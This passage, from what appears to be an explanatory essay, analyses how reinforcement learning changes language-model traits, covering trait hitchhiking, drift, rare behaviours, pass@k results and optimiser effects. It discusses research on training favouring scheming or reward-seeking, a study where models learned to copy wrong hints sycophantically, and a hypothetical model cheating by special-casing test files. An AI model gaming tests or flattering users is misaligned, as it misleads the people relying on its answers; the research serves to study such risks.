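so that an output with a weight of 1.2 has become 20% more likely. Averages under the new probabilities equal weighted averages under the old ones, and the weights themselves average 1. Therefore

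$$\Delta T_t = \mathbb{E}[\omega_t s_{t+1}] - \mathbb{E}[s_t] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\omega_t s_t] - \mathbb{E}[s_t]\big) + \mathbb{E}[\omega_t (s_{t+1} - s_t)]$$

where every average is under $P_t$. Because the average weight is 1, the bracket is a covariance, and the result is

$$\Delta T_t = \text{Cov}(\omega_t, s_t) + \mathbb{E}[\omega_t\, \Delta s_t]$$

The covariance is the selection term, which is positive if outputs with more of the trait have gained probability. The transmission term measures changes in the trait score of a fixed output. If the trait is a property of the text, such as containing a warning, the same text has the same score whichever version of the model wrote it, so the transmission term is zero. The term can be nonzero if the trait is a pattern of activity inside the network, because the same text may produce a different pattern after an update.

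In the four-output example, the weights are 1.062, 0.961, 0.905 and 1.000. Their covariance with the trait is 0.015, which is exactly the rise. Covariance with reward gave the wrong answer because the weights aren't proportional to reward. For a small natural-gradient step, the weights are a constant plus a positive multiple of reward, so the two covariances have the same sign.

Soubki and colleagues call it trait hitchhiking when training amplifies or suppresses a trait that the reward doesn't explicitly target. They compare this to Dmitry Belyaev's experiment, begun in 1959, in which he bred silver foxes only for tameness. Within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats.

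### Hitchhiking in a table and in small models

Their simplest experiment used the table of 512 prompts with 16 outputs each. Every output had a hidden quality that determined its chance of earning a reward. The researchers assigned the trait at random, with an adjustable correlation with quality, and trained the table for 2,000 GRPO updates. The trait had no effect on reward, yet it became more common when its correlation with quality was positive and less common when the correlation was negative. All outputs started out equally likely. Squaring equal probabilities only rescales them, so zero covariance and a zero inner product are the same condition at the start, and this is the one kind of policy for which the four-output counterexample cannot arise.

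The next experiment measured sycophancy in a real model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint such as a user's guess, and earned a reward only for correct answers. The researchers varied how often the hint was right during training. They then tested the model on 512 questions, each presented with two different wrong hints, and measured how much its answers followed the hints. A score of 0 means changing the hint had no effect, and 1 means the model always copied the hint.

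| Accuracy of hints in training | Influence of wrong hints after training |
|---|---|
| No hints | Near 0 |
| 10% | Near 0 |
| 25% | Near 0 |
| 50%, 75% or 90% | Near 1 |

With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time carries no information, since it is equally likely to be any letter whatever the correct answer. Copying it earns the same reward as guessing, so copying is uncorrelated with reward for a model that can only guess. For a model that can do some of the arithmetic, copying lowers reward. When the hint is right 10% of the time, copying is worse than guessing. Copying ended near zero in both conditions, so the experiment doesn't distinguish a trait that is irrelevant to reward from one that reward discourages.

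The analogy with foxes also fits the high-accuracy conditions only loosely. Floppy ears did nothing to make a fox tame, whereas copying a hint that is right 90% of the time is an effective way to earn the reward. The result is troubling because even a model trained with hints that were wrong half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the test.

In a third experiment, the researchers measured the internal activity of Qwen3.5-2B-Base during 20 GRPO updates on mathematical word problems. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks this activity down into thousands of separate features, and tracked 15 of them: the five most positively correlated with correct answers before training, the five most negatively correlated, and five controls with almost no correlation. To rule out transmission, they trained only the layers above the one they measured. The positively correlated features generally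 rose and the negatively correlated ones generally fell. Both groups levelled off after three to five updates, although accuracy kept improving. The controls stayed close to their starting levels overall.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with every layer trainable, transmission was large for some features. Its average size was 55% of the observed change for the positively correlated group and 2% for the negatively correlated group. One feature was positively correlated with correct answers but still declined over the first three updates. Selection raised it by about 0.10 because outputs that activated it became more likely. Transmission lowered it by about 0.15 because the same text now activated it less. The pattern was the same in all three training runs.

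The controls, which had no correlation with reward at the start, provide the most direct evidence on orthogonality. Over those three updates, selection lowered three of the five controls in every run, with 95% confidence intervals that excluded zero. The effects were small, at most 0.06, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.85 for the ten correlated features. But chance would be as likely to raise a feature as to lower it, and these three fell in every run, so the changes were systematic.

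Part of the reason may be how the researchers measured the correlation. They pooled outputs from many questions, whereas GRPO compares outputs only with others for the same question. A feature might be more active on easy questions, which the model usually gets right, but also more active in the wrong answers to any given question. These two tendencies could cancel in the pooled correlation, and GRPO would still suppress the feature. Two other possible reasons are the squared probabilities and a correlation that appears after the first update, as in the four-output example.

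### What the equation can't predict

The Price estimates matched the measured changes closely, with a correlation of 0.98 in the experiment with frozen lower layers. This agreement does little to test the theory, because the Price equation is an identity that holds for any change in probabilities, whatever its cause. A mismatch could come only from errors in sampling or measurement, so the match shows that the researchers could estimate the terms accurately from a few hundred outputs.

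Calculating the weights requires the model from both before and after the step. The equation can therefore divide a past change between selection and transmission, but it can't forecast the next one. Soubki and colleagues acknowledge this, and they leave to future work the additional rule a forecast would need for how the policy and the trait scores change from step to step.

Their remark that a trait can't rise or fall if no output displays it is correct for their table, but it rarely applies to a language model, which gives some probability to every possible string of tokens. A property of the text would meet this condition only if no possible string could show it, which is a far stronger requirement than absence from the rollouts.

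A selection term estimated from a sample can be zero even when the true term is not. Suppose a training step raises the probability of some behaviour from one in a million to one in a thousand. Outputs with the behaviour have a weight of 1,000, and the true selection term is about 0.001, which matches the rise in probability. Now suppose the term is estimated from 512 outputs sampled before the step, the number that Soubki and colleagues used for each update in their experiment on internal features. There is a 99.95% chance that none of them shows the behaviour. In that case every trait score in the sample is zero, so the estimate is zero too, although the step made the behaviour a thousand times as common.

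The choice of prompts also matters, because Soubki and colleagues measure traits on prompts held back from training. A behaviour can therefore be missing from every training rollout and still have a large selection term on the test prompts, as accuracy on B questions does in the experiment with Alice and Bob. For internal traits, the remark also fails because transmission can make a feature active on text that didn't activate it before, even if no output's probability changes.

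### From accounting to causes

Knowing that outputs with a trait gained probability doesn't explain why they did. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team, which includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, checked the framework against several reinforcement learning pipelines and models. Arguments about why training might favour scheming or reward-seeking have mostly been qualitative, and the team wants a common set of measurements so that researchers can compare those arguments and direct their remedies at the pressure responsible.

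Variety in the training tasks may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training should favour reward-seeking reasoning, in which a model thinks about what will earn reward, over habits that earn the same reward without such thoughts. It hypothesises that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if the training is diverse enough. The boundary between the two outcomes is close to a straight line when the initial frequency of reward-seeking and the diversity of training are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

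The expected reward $J$ is an average over tasks, so the inner product that defines orthogonality is an average too. On a single task, reward-seeking may do no better than a habit suited to that task. But a way of thinking that works on every task can gain from the whole mixture, whereas the habit gains only from its own task. A disposition could therefore be orthogonal to the reward on algebra alone but far from orthogonal to the reward on algebra, programming and customer service together.

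### Drift between equally rewarded behaviours

The changes described so far all follow from the exact gradient. Real training estimates the gradient from a finite sample, and sampling noise can cause drift, which is a change in a trait that has no average link with reward.

Suppose a model answers the ladder problem correctly with a friendly remark 25% of the time, correctly without the remark 25% of the time, and wrongly 50% of the time. A group of eight rollouts happens to contain three correct answers with the remark, one without it, and four wrong answers. GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer −1. With a step size of 0.1 per sample, the logit for correct answers with the remark rises by 0.3 and the logit for those without it rises by 0.1. The share of correct answers that include the remark rises from 50% to 55%, although the remark never affected a score.

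Four correct answers split evenly between the two kinds only 37.5% of the time, so most groups like this one have more of one kind. Larger batches would average out many of these imbalances.

Under the ordinary softmax gradient, an early accident tends to grow. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of two equally rewarded outputs with advantage $A$, the logarithm of their ratio changes at the rate

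$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_1}{p_2} = A\,(p_1 - p_2)$$

At an exact tie the rate is zero, so the preference for one output over the other is reward-orthogonal. Any imbalance ends the orthogonality, and while $A$ is positive the likelier output keeps pulling ahead, so the tie is unstable. Under the natural gradient, the exact rate is zero at any ratio. Sampling would still move the preference at random, but nothing would systematically amplify the movement.

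Geodesic simulated a policy choosing among three actions, two equally good and one worse. The update rule is equivalent to GRPO with one update per batch and no division by the standard deviation. With the exact gradient, whichever good action started out more likely came to dominate. With sampled updates, runs that began with the two good actions equally likely ended with very different mixtures, depending on what the policy sampled early on. The final mixtures varied less with a larger batch and a lower learning rate.

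In *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning*, the main systematic change per step is proportional to the learning rate, while the variance of the random change is proportional to the square of the learning rate. If the learning rate is halved, learning the same amount takes about twice as many steps, but each step has a quarter of the variance, so the total variance halves.

Geodesic gives the example of a model that could feel happy or distressed while completing a coding task, with the same reward either way. The model's starting point and early sampling could then determine which state prevails. Geodesic suggests testing this directly on language models by teaching a model an irrelevant habit, such as referring to bugs in code as goblins, varying how often the habit appears before reinforcement learning, and measuring how often it appears afterwards.

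Drift can also change a disposition that never appears in the rollouts. In a network, the sampled gradient is the exact gradient plus random error. A reward-orthogonal disposition is orthogonal to the exact gradient but may not be orthogonal to the error, in which case each step moves it up or down at random. If these changes are independent and typically one hundredth of a percentage point, 10,000 steps would move the disposition by about one percentage point, because random changes accumulate with the square root of their number. Changes of the same size in a consistent direction would add up to 100 percentage points if nothing slowed them down. In a table, unvisited rows don't change in either way, because both the gradient and its sampling error are zero there.

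The obvious way to distinguish drift from selection is to repeat the training run. A drifting trait should end up higher in some runs and lower in others, while selection should move it in a consistent direction. A single run can't show this difference, however precise the measurements before and after training. Geodesic lists how much final traits vary across runs of real language models as one of the questions it would like others to study.

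## How rare must a behaviour be for training to miss it?

A language model gives almost every output some probability, so whether a behaviour appears during training depends on how rare it is and how many rollouts the run contains.

If a behaviour has probability $p$ per rollout, the expected number of appearances in $N$ independent rollouts is $Np$. The chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-Np}$$

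The table gives both figures for a small run, for the 416,000 rollouts of the algebra example, and for a large run.

| Probability per rollout | 12,800 rollouts | 416,000 rollouts | 10 million rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.28 expected; 72% chance of at least one | 42 expected; almost certain | 1,000 expected; almost certain |
| 1 in a million | 0.013 expected; 1.3% | 0.42 expected; 34% | 10 expected; almost certain |
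| 1 in a billion | 0.00001 expected; 0.001% | 0.0004 expected; 0.04% | 0.01 expected; 1% |

In the algebra run, a behaviour has at least a 95% chance of appearing if its probability is above about one in 140,000, and at least a 95% chance of never appearing if its probability is below about one in 8 million. Between those two values, whether it appears is largely luck.

By the same arithmetic, finding no example of a behaviour in 416,000 rollouts shows, with 95% confidence, only that its probability was below about one in 140,000 per rollout. A model that then answered 100 million similar prompts could still show the behaviour about 700 times.

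Whether training misses a behaviour depends on the probability with which the trainer samples it, which may differ from the model's own probability. Many trainers set a temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens likelier and unlikely ones rarer. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) used 0.7 for its rollouts. At that temperature, a token with a one-in-10,000 chance and a single likely alternative drops to about one in 500,000.

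The formula also assumes that $p$ stays constant. Suppose a run samples 1,000 rollouts per step, and a behaviour starts with a probability of one in 100,000 per rollout. If that probability holds for 10,000 steps, the behaviour should appear about 100 times. But if the probability falls by 1% at every step, as it might while training reinforces other behaviours, the expected number of appearances never exceeds one, however long the run continues.

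### Rare contexts and rare choices

The probability $p$ is the chance that a suitable context arises multiplied by the chance of the behaviour in that context. In their survey of post-training, Zhao and colleagues similarly distinguish between the contexts a model reaches and the actions available to it there.

A model may have a 99% chance of warning about bleach when a prompt calls for it, but algebra training contains no such prompts, so the warning would never appear however long the training ran. A model that could cheat on every programming problem, but does so only once in a million attempts, would eventually cheat during training if it practised on enough problems.

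Even when the product is the same, the two cases differ in training. Suppose two models are each trained on 1,600 prompts with eight rollouts per prompt, or 12,800 rollouts in total. For the first model, every prompt mentions a danger, but the model warns about it only once in 10,000 rollouts. The second model always warns about a danger, but only one prompt in 10,000 mentions one. Both should produce 1.28 warnings on average. The first has a 72% chance of producing at least one, but the second has only a 15% chance, because its warnings come eight at a time. There is then no rollout without a warning for GRPO to compare them with, and since right and wrong answers all carry the warning, the direct updates to it largely cancel.

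Training can also make a context rarer, because the context includes the model's own text. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* gives the example of a model that completes the words "We had a". The reward is 1 for "wedding", 0.5 for "party", and 2 for a party at a particular restaurant. Until the model names the restaurant, "party" scores below average and becomes less likely. The completion with the highest reward starts with "party", so it becomes less likely too, before the model has ever produced it. A model might also influence what it explores, in which case its dispositions would help determine $p$.

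### What one appearance does

For a GRPO group in which a fraction $r$ of the answers is right, *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) derives an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-r)/r}$ for each right answer and $-\sqrt{r/(1-r)}$ for each wrong one. If one rollout in a group of eight succeeds, it gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. In an evenly split group, each right answer gets only +1. A lone success in a group of 16 gets +3.87, according to *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026).

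When a rare behaviour is the only one that succeeds, each success therefore reinforces it strongly. Suppose the right answer to a problem has a probability of one in 10,000, and a single wrong answer has nearly all the rest. With a tabular policy and the earlier step size of 0.1 per sample, one success makes the right answer 1.7 times as likely. The first success takes 10,000 attempts on average, the second about 5,900 more and the third about 3,500 more. Continuing the series gives a total of roughly 24,000 attempts, about 40% of which come before the first success. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that a similar pattern can occur when a model trains on problems of graded difficulty. Reward on the harder problems can stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly.

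Much of the size of this push comes from GRPO dividing by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits this division. Under Dr. GRPO, a lone success in a group of eight gets an advantage of +0.875, compared with +0.5 for a success in a group where half the attempts succeed.

A rare behaviour that makes no difference to the score gets no consistent push, only drift.

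A single update can still be large. A lone success may be a lucky guess, and *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* shows that GRPO amplifies lucky successes along with reasoned ones. If only one of eight sampled answers is right, it gets an advantage of +2.65, and so does any irrelevant remark it happens to contain.

A correct answer also earns less credit when other answers in its group are correct. If five correct answers in a group use a familiar method and one uses a rare method, the familiar method gets five times as much credit in total. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) proposes redistributing the credit for this reason. When every answer in a group gets the same reward, an appearance of the rare behaviour has no direct effect on training. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would have uniform rewards on a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with known success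 rates.

### Does training go beyond what the base model samples?

If reward training can directly reinforce only what the model samples, it should mostly turn occasional successes into regular ones. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@256 roughly measures what the model can do at all.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their reward-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, gave similar results.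 Raising the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 helped slightly, but the base model still did better given many attempts.

Guessing doesn't explain much of the result on a set of school mathematics problems, even though a base model with hundreds of attempts can guess an answer. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable questions in the set. The base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 such questions it answered, and the trained model had one to 23 of its 25.

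In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao and colleagues could trace the amplified behaviour to pretraining because they pretrained their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. The pretraining data contained solutions in several formats, such as two styles of code and ordinary prose. During PPO on school mathematics, one format became dominant within the first pass through the data and the others almost vanished. The dominant format was not always the most common one at the start. In one model, a format that started at 28% of outputs displaced one that started at 62%. When the researchers doubled the amount of the displaced format in the pretraining data, it became dominant instead, although the other format was still more accurate at the start. Initial frequency alone can't predict which behaviour training will amplify, but in each case the model had learned the dominant format in pretraining.

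Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, gave the models far more attempts, up to 16,384 per question on some tasks. On one set of graph-colouring puzzles, reward training raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts the base and trained models both solved every puzzle. Across 3,404 questions of many kinds, one trained model solved 48 that its base model never did and failed on 175 that the base model had solved. Some of these differences must be luck, since a question that a model solves on average once in $n$ attempts has only a 63% chance of being solved in any $n$ attempts. But luck should produce about as many gains as losses. *What Broke & Why* (2026) also found a small gain in pass@1 and a fall in pass@64, from 66.7% to 63.3%, for a 14-billion-parameter model.

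Pass@k counts solved problems, so it can miss a new method for solving a problem the model could already solve. To study the methods directly, Krishnamurthy and colleagues taught versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or both, and then ran GRPO on harder puzzles. The model that knew both methods learned when to use each and reached at least 95% accuracy. The forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%. Reinforcement learning improved the methods the models already had, but the researchers saw no new ones emerge.

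### How new behaviour comes within reach

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest contrary result. They invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots, so that no model could have seen it in pretraining. A 4-billion-parameter model scored zero at pass@128 on one family of these puzzles before training, and solved every test puzzle afterwards.

A model that very occasionally solves these puzzles could still score zero on that test. With 100 test puzzles, a zero means 12,800 failed attempts, which would happen 28% of the time if the model succeeded on average once in 10,000 tries. However, ordinary GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress, so successes were probably too rare to turn up during training.

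Sun and colleagues got round this by first rewarding the model for the share of tests its program passed. Complete solutions remained below 1%, and the researchers then switched back to the pass-or-fail reward. The success rate stayed under 1% for about 450 steps, then jumped to nearly 100%. Each step used 768 rollouts, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would have produced about 35 successes over those 450 steps.

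In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) located the boundary more systematically. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on arithmetic problems of 2 to 10 steps, then ran GRPO on 200,000 samples from various ranges of difficulty. On familiar problems, pass@1 rose but pass@128 didn't. Training on problems of 11 to 14 steps, which the base model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 on harder problems by up to 42%. A solution counted as correct only if every reasoning step was right.

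A second experiment varied how much of the pretraining data presented problems in a second kind of story. When that share was zero or 0.1%, reinforcement learning failed to carry the skill over to those stories, even though half of the problems used in reinforcement learning were told that way. It succeeded when the share was 1%. These percentages describe pretraining data rather than the probability of a rollout, so they don't give a general threshold for $p$.

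People can also supply the first examples. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that ordinary reward training lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points across five models. They then ran three rounds of training, each starting with a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near or beyond the limit of what the model could solve. Pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the base models. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), direct reinforcement learning on chains of four text operations stayed below 3% accuracy. After supervised training raised accuracy to 40–48%, reinforcement learning raised it further to 50–61%. Both results are consistent with the argument about sampling, because supervised examples introduced the missing behaviour.

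Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* that a model can do this without such help. They used GRPO on 200 problems to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the trained model solved five that the base model couldn't and lost one. The result was the same for questions that needed two independent searches. On mathematics, which wasn't part of the training, it gained three and lost three.

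These are small numbers. If each change were equally likely to go either way, six changes would split at least as unevenly as five to one 22% of the time, although for the two kinds of search question together the figure is about 4%. Zhai and colleagues also conclude that training worked by favouring some of the base model's existing strategies, and that it mainly improved how the model used what it found.

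Existing habits can combine into a new behaviour because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If a behaviour needs three steps and the model takes each with a 1% chance, the sequence has a one-in-a-million chance. If training on other tasks raises each step to 90%, the sequence becomes 73% likely, even if no rollout has contained it.

*Composition-RL* (2026) reports an effect of this kind. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 69% accuracy on three-part problems after training on pairs of joined problems, compared with 40% after training on the original problems. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) similarly found in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that models trained to combine numbers into a target value could use arrangements of operations that were new to them. But the multiplication is accurate only if each step works as well in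 combination as alone, and often it doesn't. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually couldn't solve problems that required both, and accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero.

These routes could also lead to unwanted behaviour. A model that has never cheated on a programming task might first learn to read the test files, because that helps it write correct code, and separately learn to write special cases for awkward inputs. It would then be much more likely than at the start to cheat by writing a special case for each test. Algebra practice provides no obvious route to the warning about bleach, because no part of the warning helps to solve the problem.

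## Which other parts of the training algorithm reach unsampled behaviour?

Besides reward, reinforcement learning usually includes penalties and bonuses that keep training stable, and an optimiser, which converts gradients into parameter changes and has effects of its own. Most of these parts change the model only through the contexts that training visits. Weight decay is an exception because it acts on every parameter, including any that matter only for behaviour that training never samples, such as warnings about bleach.

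| Part of the algorithm | What it acts on | Which way it pushes |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, sampled form | Sampled tokens | Back towards the original model |
| KL penalty, full-vocabulary form | Every possible token in visited contexts | Back towards the original model |
| Entropy bonus | Every possible token in visited contexts, or only sampled tokens if it is part of the advantage | Towards a more even spread of probability |
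| PPO's value loss, with shared layers | The shared parameters, through visited contexts | Towards better predictions of reward, with no fixed direction for behaviour |
| Clipping | Sampled tokens | The upper limit favours likely tokens and the lower limit protects unlikely ones |
| Weight decay | All parameters | Towards zero |
| Momentum in Adam | All parameters with recent gradients | The same way as recent steps |
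| Per-parameter scaling in Adam | All parameters with recent gradients | The same way as the gradient in each parameter, but with more equal step sizes |
| Supervised or pretraining data | Every token of the added text | Towards that text |

### The KL penalty

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Many recipes subtract a multiple $\beta$ of it from the expected reward, to keep the policy near a frozen copy of the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

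$$\text{KL} = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

At the start of training the two models are identical and the penalty has no effect. Once they differ, a step of size $\eta$ on the exact penalty changes the logit of output $j$ in a visited context by

$$\Delta z_j = -\eta \beta\, \pi_j \left( \log \frac{\pi_j}{\pi_{\text{ref},j}} - \text{KL} \right)$$

In the earlier four-output example, one GRPO step raised A from 50% to 57% and lowered the unsampled output D from 1% to 0.94%. Per unit of $\eta\beta$, the penalty would then raise D's logit by 0.0007 and lower A's by 0.073. The change to D's logit is small because the penalty's gradient, like the reward gradient, contains the factor $\pi_j$, which is small for rare outputs. D's probability still recovers, but about 97% of the recovery comes from changes to the other logits, mainly the fall in A's.

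A program can sum over the whole vocabulary at each position in a rollout, but there are far too many possible complete outputs to calculate the penalty exactly. Common implementations therefore estimate it from the sampled tokens. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared two such estimators. K1 is the logarithm of the ratio between a token's current and original probabilities. K3, which GRPO uses, is $r - 1 - \log r$, where $r$ is the original probability divided by the current one. Both give the right value on average, but that doesn't guarantee the right gradient.

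Subtracting K1 from the reward gives a gradient that is right on average. If K1 is put directly into the loss instead, its average gradient is zero, so it adds noise without pulling the model back toward the reference model. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, training became unstable at two of the four penalty strengths. Training with K3 in the loss was stable, although K3's gradient is biased there. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes a corrected version of K3 whose value and gradient are both right on average.

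Sampling matters most when training has already suppressed a behaviour. Suppose D's probability has fallen from 1% to one in a million. K3 in the loss would raise D's logit by about 0.01 per unit of $\eta\beta$ on average, but nearly all of that comes from the one sample in a million that contains D, which gets a weight of about 10,000. Until D is sampled, its logit gets almost no push. The exact penalty would act on every visit, but would raise the logit by only about 0.00001 per unit of $\eta\beta$.

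Neither form compares the two models on prompts outside the training set. A KL penalty computed on algebra prompts therefore does not directly limit how much the model's warnings about bleach can change. It may limit that change indirectly by restricting how far the algebra training moves the parameters.

### The entropy bonus and the value loss

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. An entropy bonus rewards a more even spread, which discourages the model from settling on one answer too early. For a policy with entropy $H$, the exact gradient of the bonus changes each logit in proportion to $-\pi_j(\log \pi_j + H)$. At the starting probabilities of the four-output example, it raises D's logit by 0.035 per unit of step size and lowers A's by 0.19. If D started at one in a million, its logit would rise by only about 0.00001 per unit of step size, so the bonus does little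 for very rare behaviours.

Some recipes add the bonus to the advantage instead. *The Past Is Not Past* (2026), a paper on shaping rewards with a memory of earlier attempts, includes a baseline that adds a per-token entropy term to GRPO's advantage. That version directly reinforces only the tokens the model sampled.

PPO also trains a value function, using a loss that measures how badly it predicts the reward. If the value function shares layers with the policy, this training can change parameters that also produce the model's outputs, even when the advantages are zero. With $\lambda = 0$, for example, errors in the predictions at neighbouring tokens can cancel in the advantage while both predictions remain wrong. The changes could make a warning about bleach more or less likely, because the value loss doesn't reward or penalise warnings. Language models are usually trained with a separate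 value network, which prevents this effect.

### Clipping favours some outputs over others

The clipping limits affect likely and unlikely tokens differently. The upper limit, 1.2 times a token's starting probability, mostly restricts unlikely tokens. A token that starts at 1% reaches it at 1.2%, but one that starts above 83% can never reach it, because its probability can't exceed 100%. The lower limit protects unlikely tokens from further penalties once they have lost 20% of their probability, which happens much more easily to them than to a token at 99%.

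In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured these opposing effects in a 3-billion-parameter model. They copied the model and the optimiser's state after one update, then ran the next update with each combination of limits. The upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015 and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006. Together, the two limits concentrated probability on fewer outputs.

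The direction of the effect depends on the shape of a pretrained model's probabilities. At the start of one run, a single token had at least 90% of the probability at 78% of positions. When the researchers trained a randomly initialised model, whose probabilities were close to uniform, clipping had no such effect and entropy stayed roughly constant.

Clipping also affects whether a model keeps producing rare solutions. Park and colleagues removed the upper limit while training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Average pass@32 over four benchmarks was 58.5%, compared with 53.5% under the usual limits, while single-attempt accuracy barely changed. Removing the lower limit instead gave 50.2%, but that difference was small relative to the variation between runs.

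### Weight decay

AdamW, the version of the Adam optimiser that many recipes use, multiplies every weight by slightly less than 1 at each step. With a learning rate of one in a million and weight decay of 0.1, the factor is $1 - 10^{-7}$. After 10,000 steps,

$$(1 - 10^{-7})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.999$$

so every weight has shrunk by about 0.1%, apart from any changes due to gradients. Halving the weights this way would take about 7 million steps.

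Weight decay breaks the strict guarantee for a table. If the logits are the parameters, they shrink towards zero even in rows that training never visits, and the probabilities in those rows become more equal. But the change is tiny. If the logit for warning someone about bleach starts 5 above the logit for staying silent, 10,000 steps reduce the gap to 4.995, and the probability of a warning stays at 99.3% to one decimal place. Small changes can compound across the layers of a network, but shrinking each weight by 0.1% still has only a weak effect.

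Rounding may hide even the small changes that weight decay makes. Developers often store models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers differ by at least 0.39%. If a weight started at a value that bfloat16 can represent and decay shrank it by 0.1%, saving the model in that format would round the weight back to its starting value. Rounding may also help explain a finding mentioned in the forum overview *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR*, that about 80% of parameters are unchanged after reward training, compared with about 20% after supervised fine-tuning.

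### How Adam breaks orthogonality

Adam can affect unsampled behaviour much more. It keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so a parameter with a small but steady gradient moves about as far as one with a large gradient.

Consider a model with two parameters. The gradient of expected reward is $(1, 0.01)$ and the gradient of some disposition is $(0.01, -1)$. Their inner product is

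$$1 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times (-1) = 0$$

so the disposition is reward-orthogonal. Adam's first step, however, makes both coordinates equal, giving a step in the direction $(1, 1)$. The disposition then changes by

$$1 \times 0.01 + 1 \times (-1) = -0.99$$

per unit of step, while the expected reward rises by 1.01. The second parameter provides only about 1% of the gain in reward but nearly all of the damage to the disposition. If the disposition's gradient were $(-0.01, 1)$, the same step would strengthen it by 0.99, so Adam has no general tendency to preserve or remove orthogonal dispositions.

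Equal noise in both coordinates reduces this distortion. Suppose sampling adds noise of size 10 to each coordinate in every batch. After many batches, Adam divides both by about 10, so the average step keeps roughly the original proportions and stays nearly orthogonal to the disposition. The distortion is largest when some gradients are much noisier or larger than others and the small ones are steady.

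Adam's momentum is a running average of past gradients, so when uniform rewards leave a GRPO batch with no reward gradient, Adam still takes a step in the direction of recent gradients. But a parameter whose gradient has always been zero changes only through weight decay, so Adam alone doesn't change the unvisited rows of a tabular policy.

### Supervised data in the same run

Supervised examples can directly teach a behaviour that the model would never sample. If the next token in an example has a probability of one in a million, a supervised step raises its logit by almost the full step size.

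A few warnings in a supervised data set could therefore maintain the habit during an algebra run, and a few examples of indifference could weaken it. Mixing in pretraining text trains the model to predict ordinary documents, which may preserve old habits without targeting any of them. A commenter on *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR* points out that real post-training interleaves supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs. This makes it hard to attribute a change in behaviour to reward training alone.

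### What current recipes keep

Published recipes differ most in the KL penalty. In the comparisons in *The Past Is Not Past*, GRPO has a penalty of 0.001 and DAPO has none. DAPO also raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets unlikely tokens gain more probability. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes training for science and mathematics questions, drops the penalty because the two graphics processors used for training didn't have enough memory for a second copy of the model. It also raises the upper clipping limit.

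*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that its GRPO baseline collapsed without a penalty when rewards were sparse, which is a reason to keep one. But that penalty compared the policy with the recent copy that had generated the rollouts. This slows each change but doesn't pull the model back to where it started, so it can't preserve behaviour learned in pretraining over a long run.

Training recipes often keep weight decay even when they drop the KL penalty. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) uses AdamW with the settings from the worked example, a KL coefficient of zero and 400 steps. Decay alone would shrink each weight by 0.004% over that run. Adam's gradient steps could move a typical weight of about 0.02 up to roughly 500 times as far, if they all went in the same direction. In this recipe, Adam's response to the reward gradient is therefore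 a far greater risk to a disposition than weight decay is.

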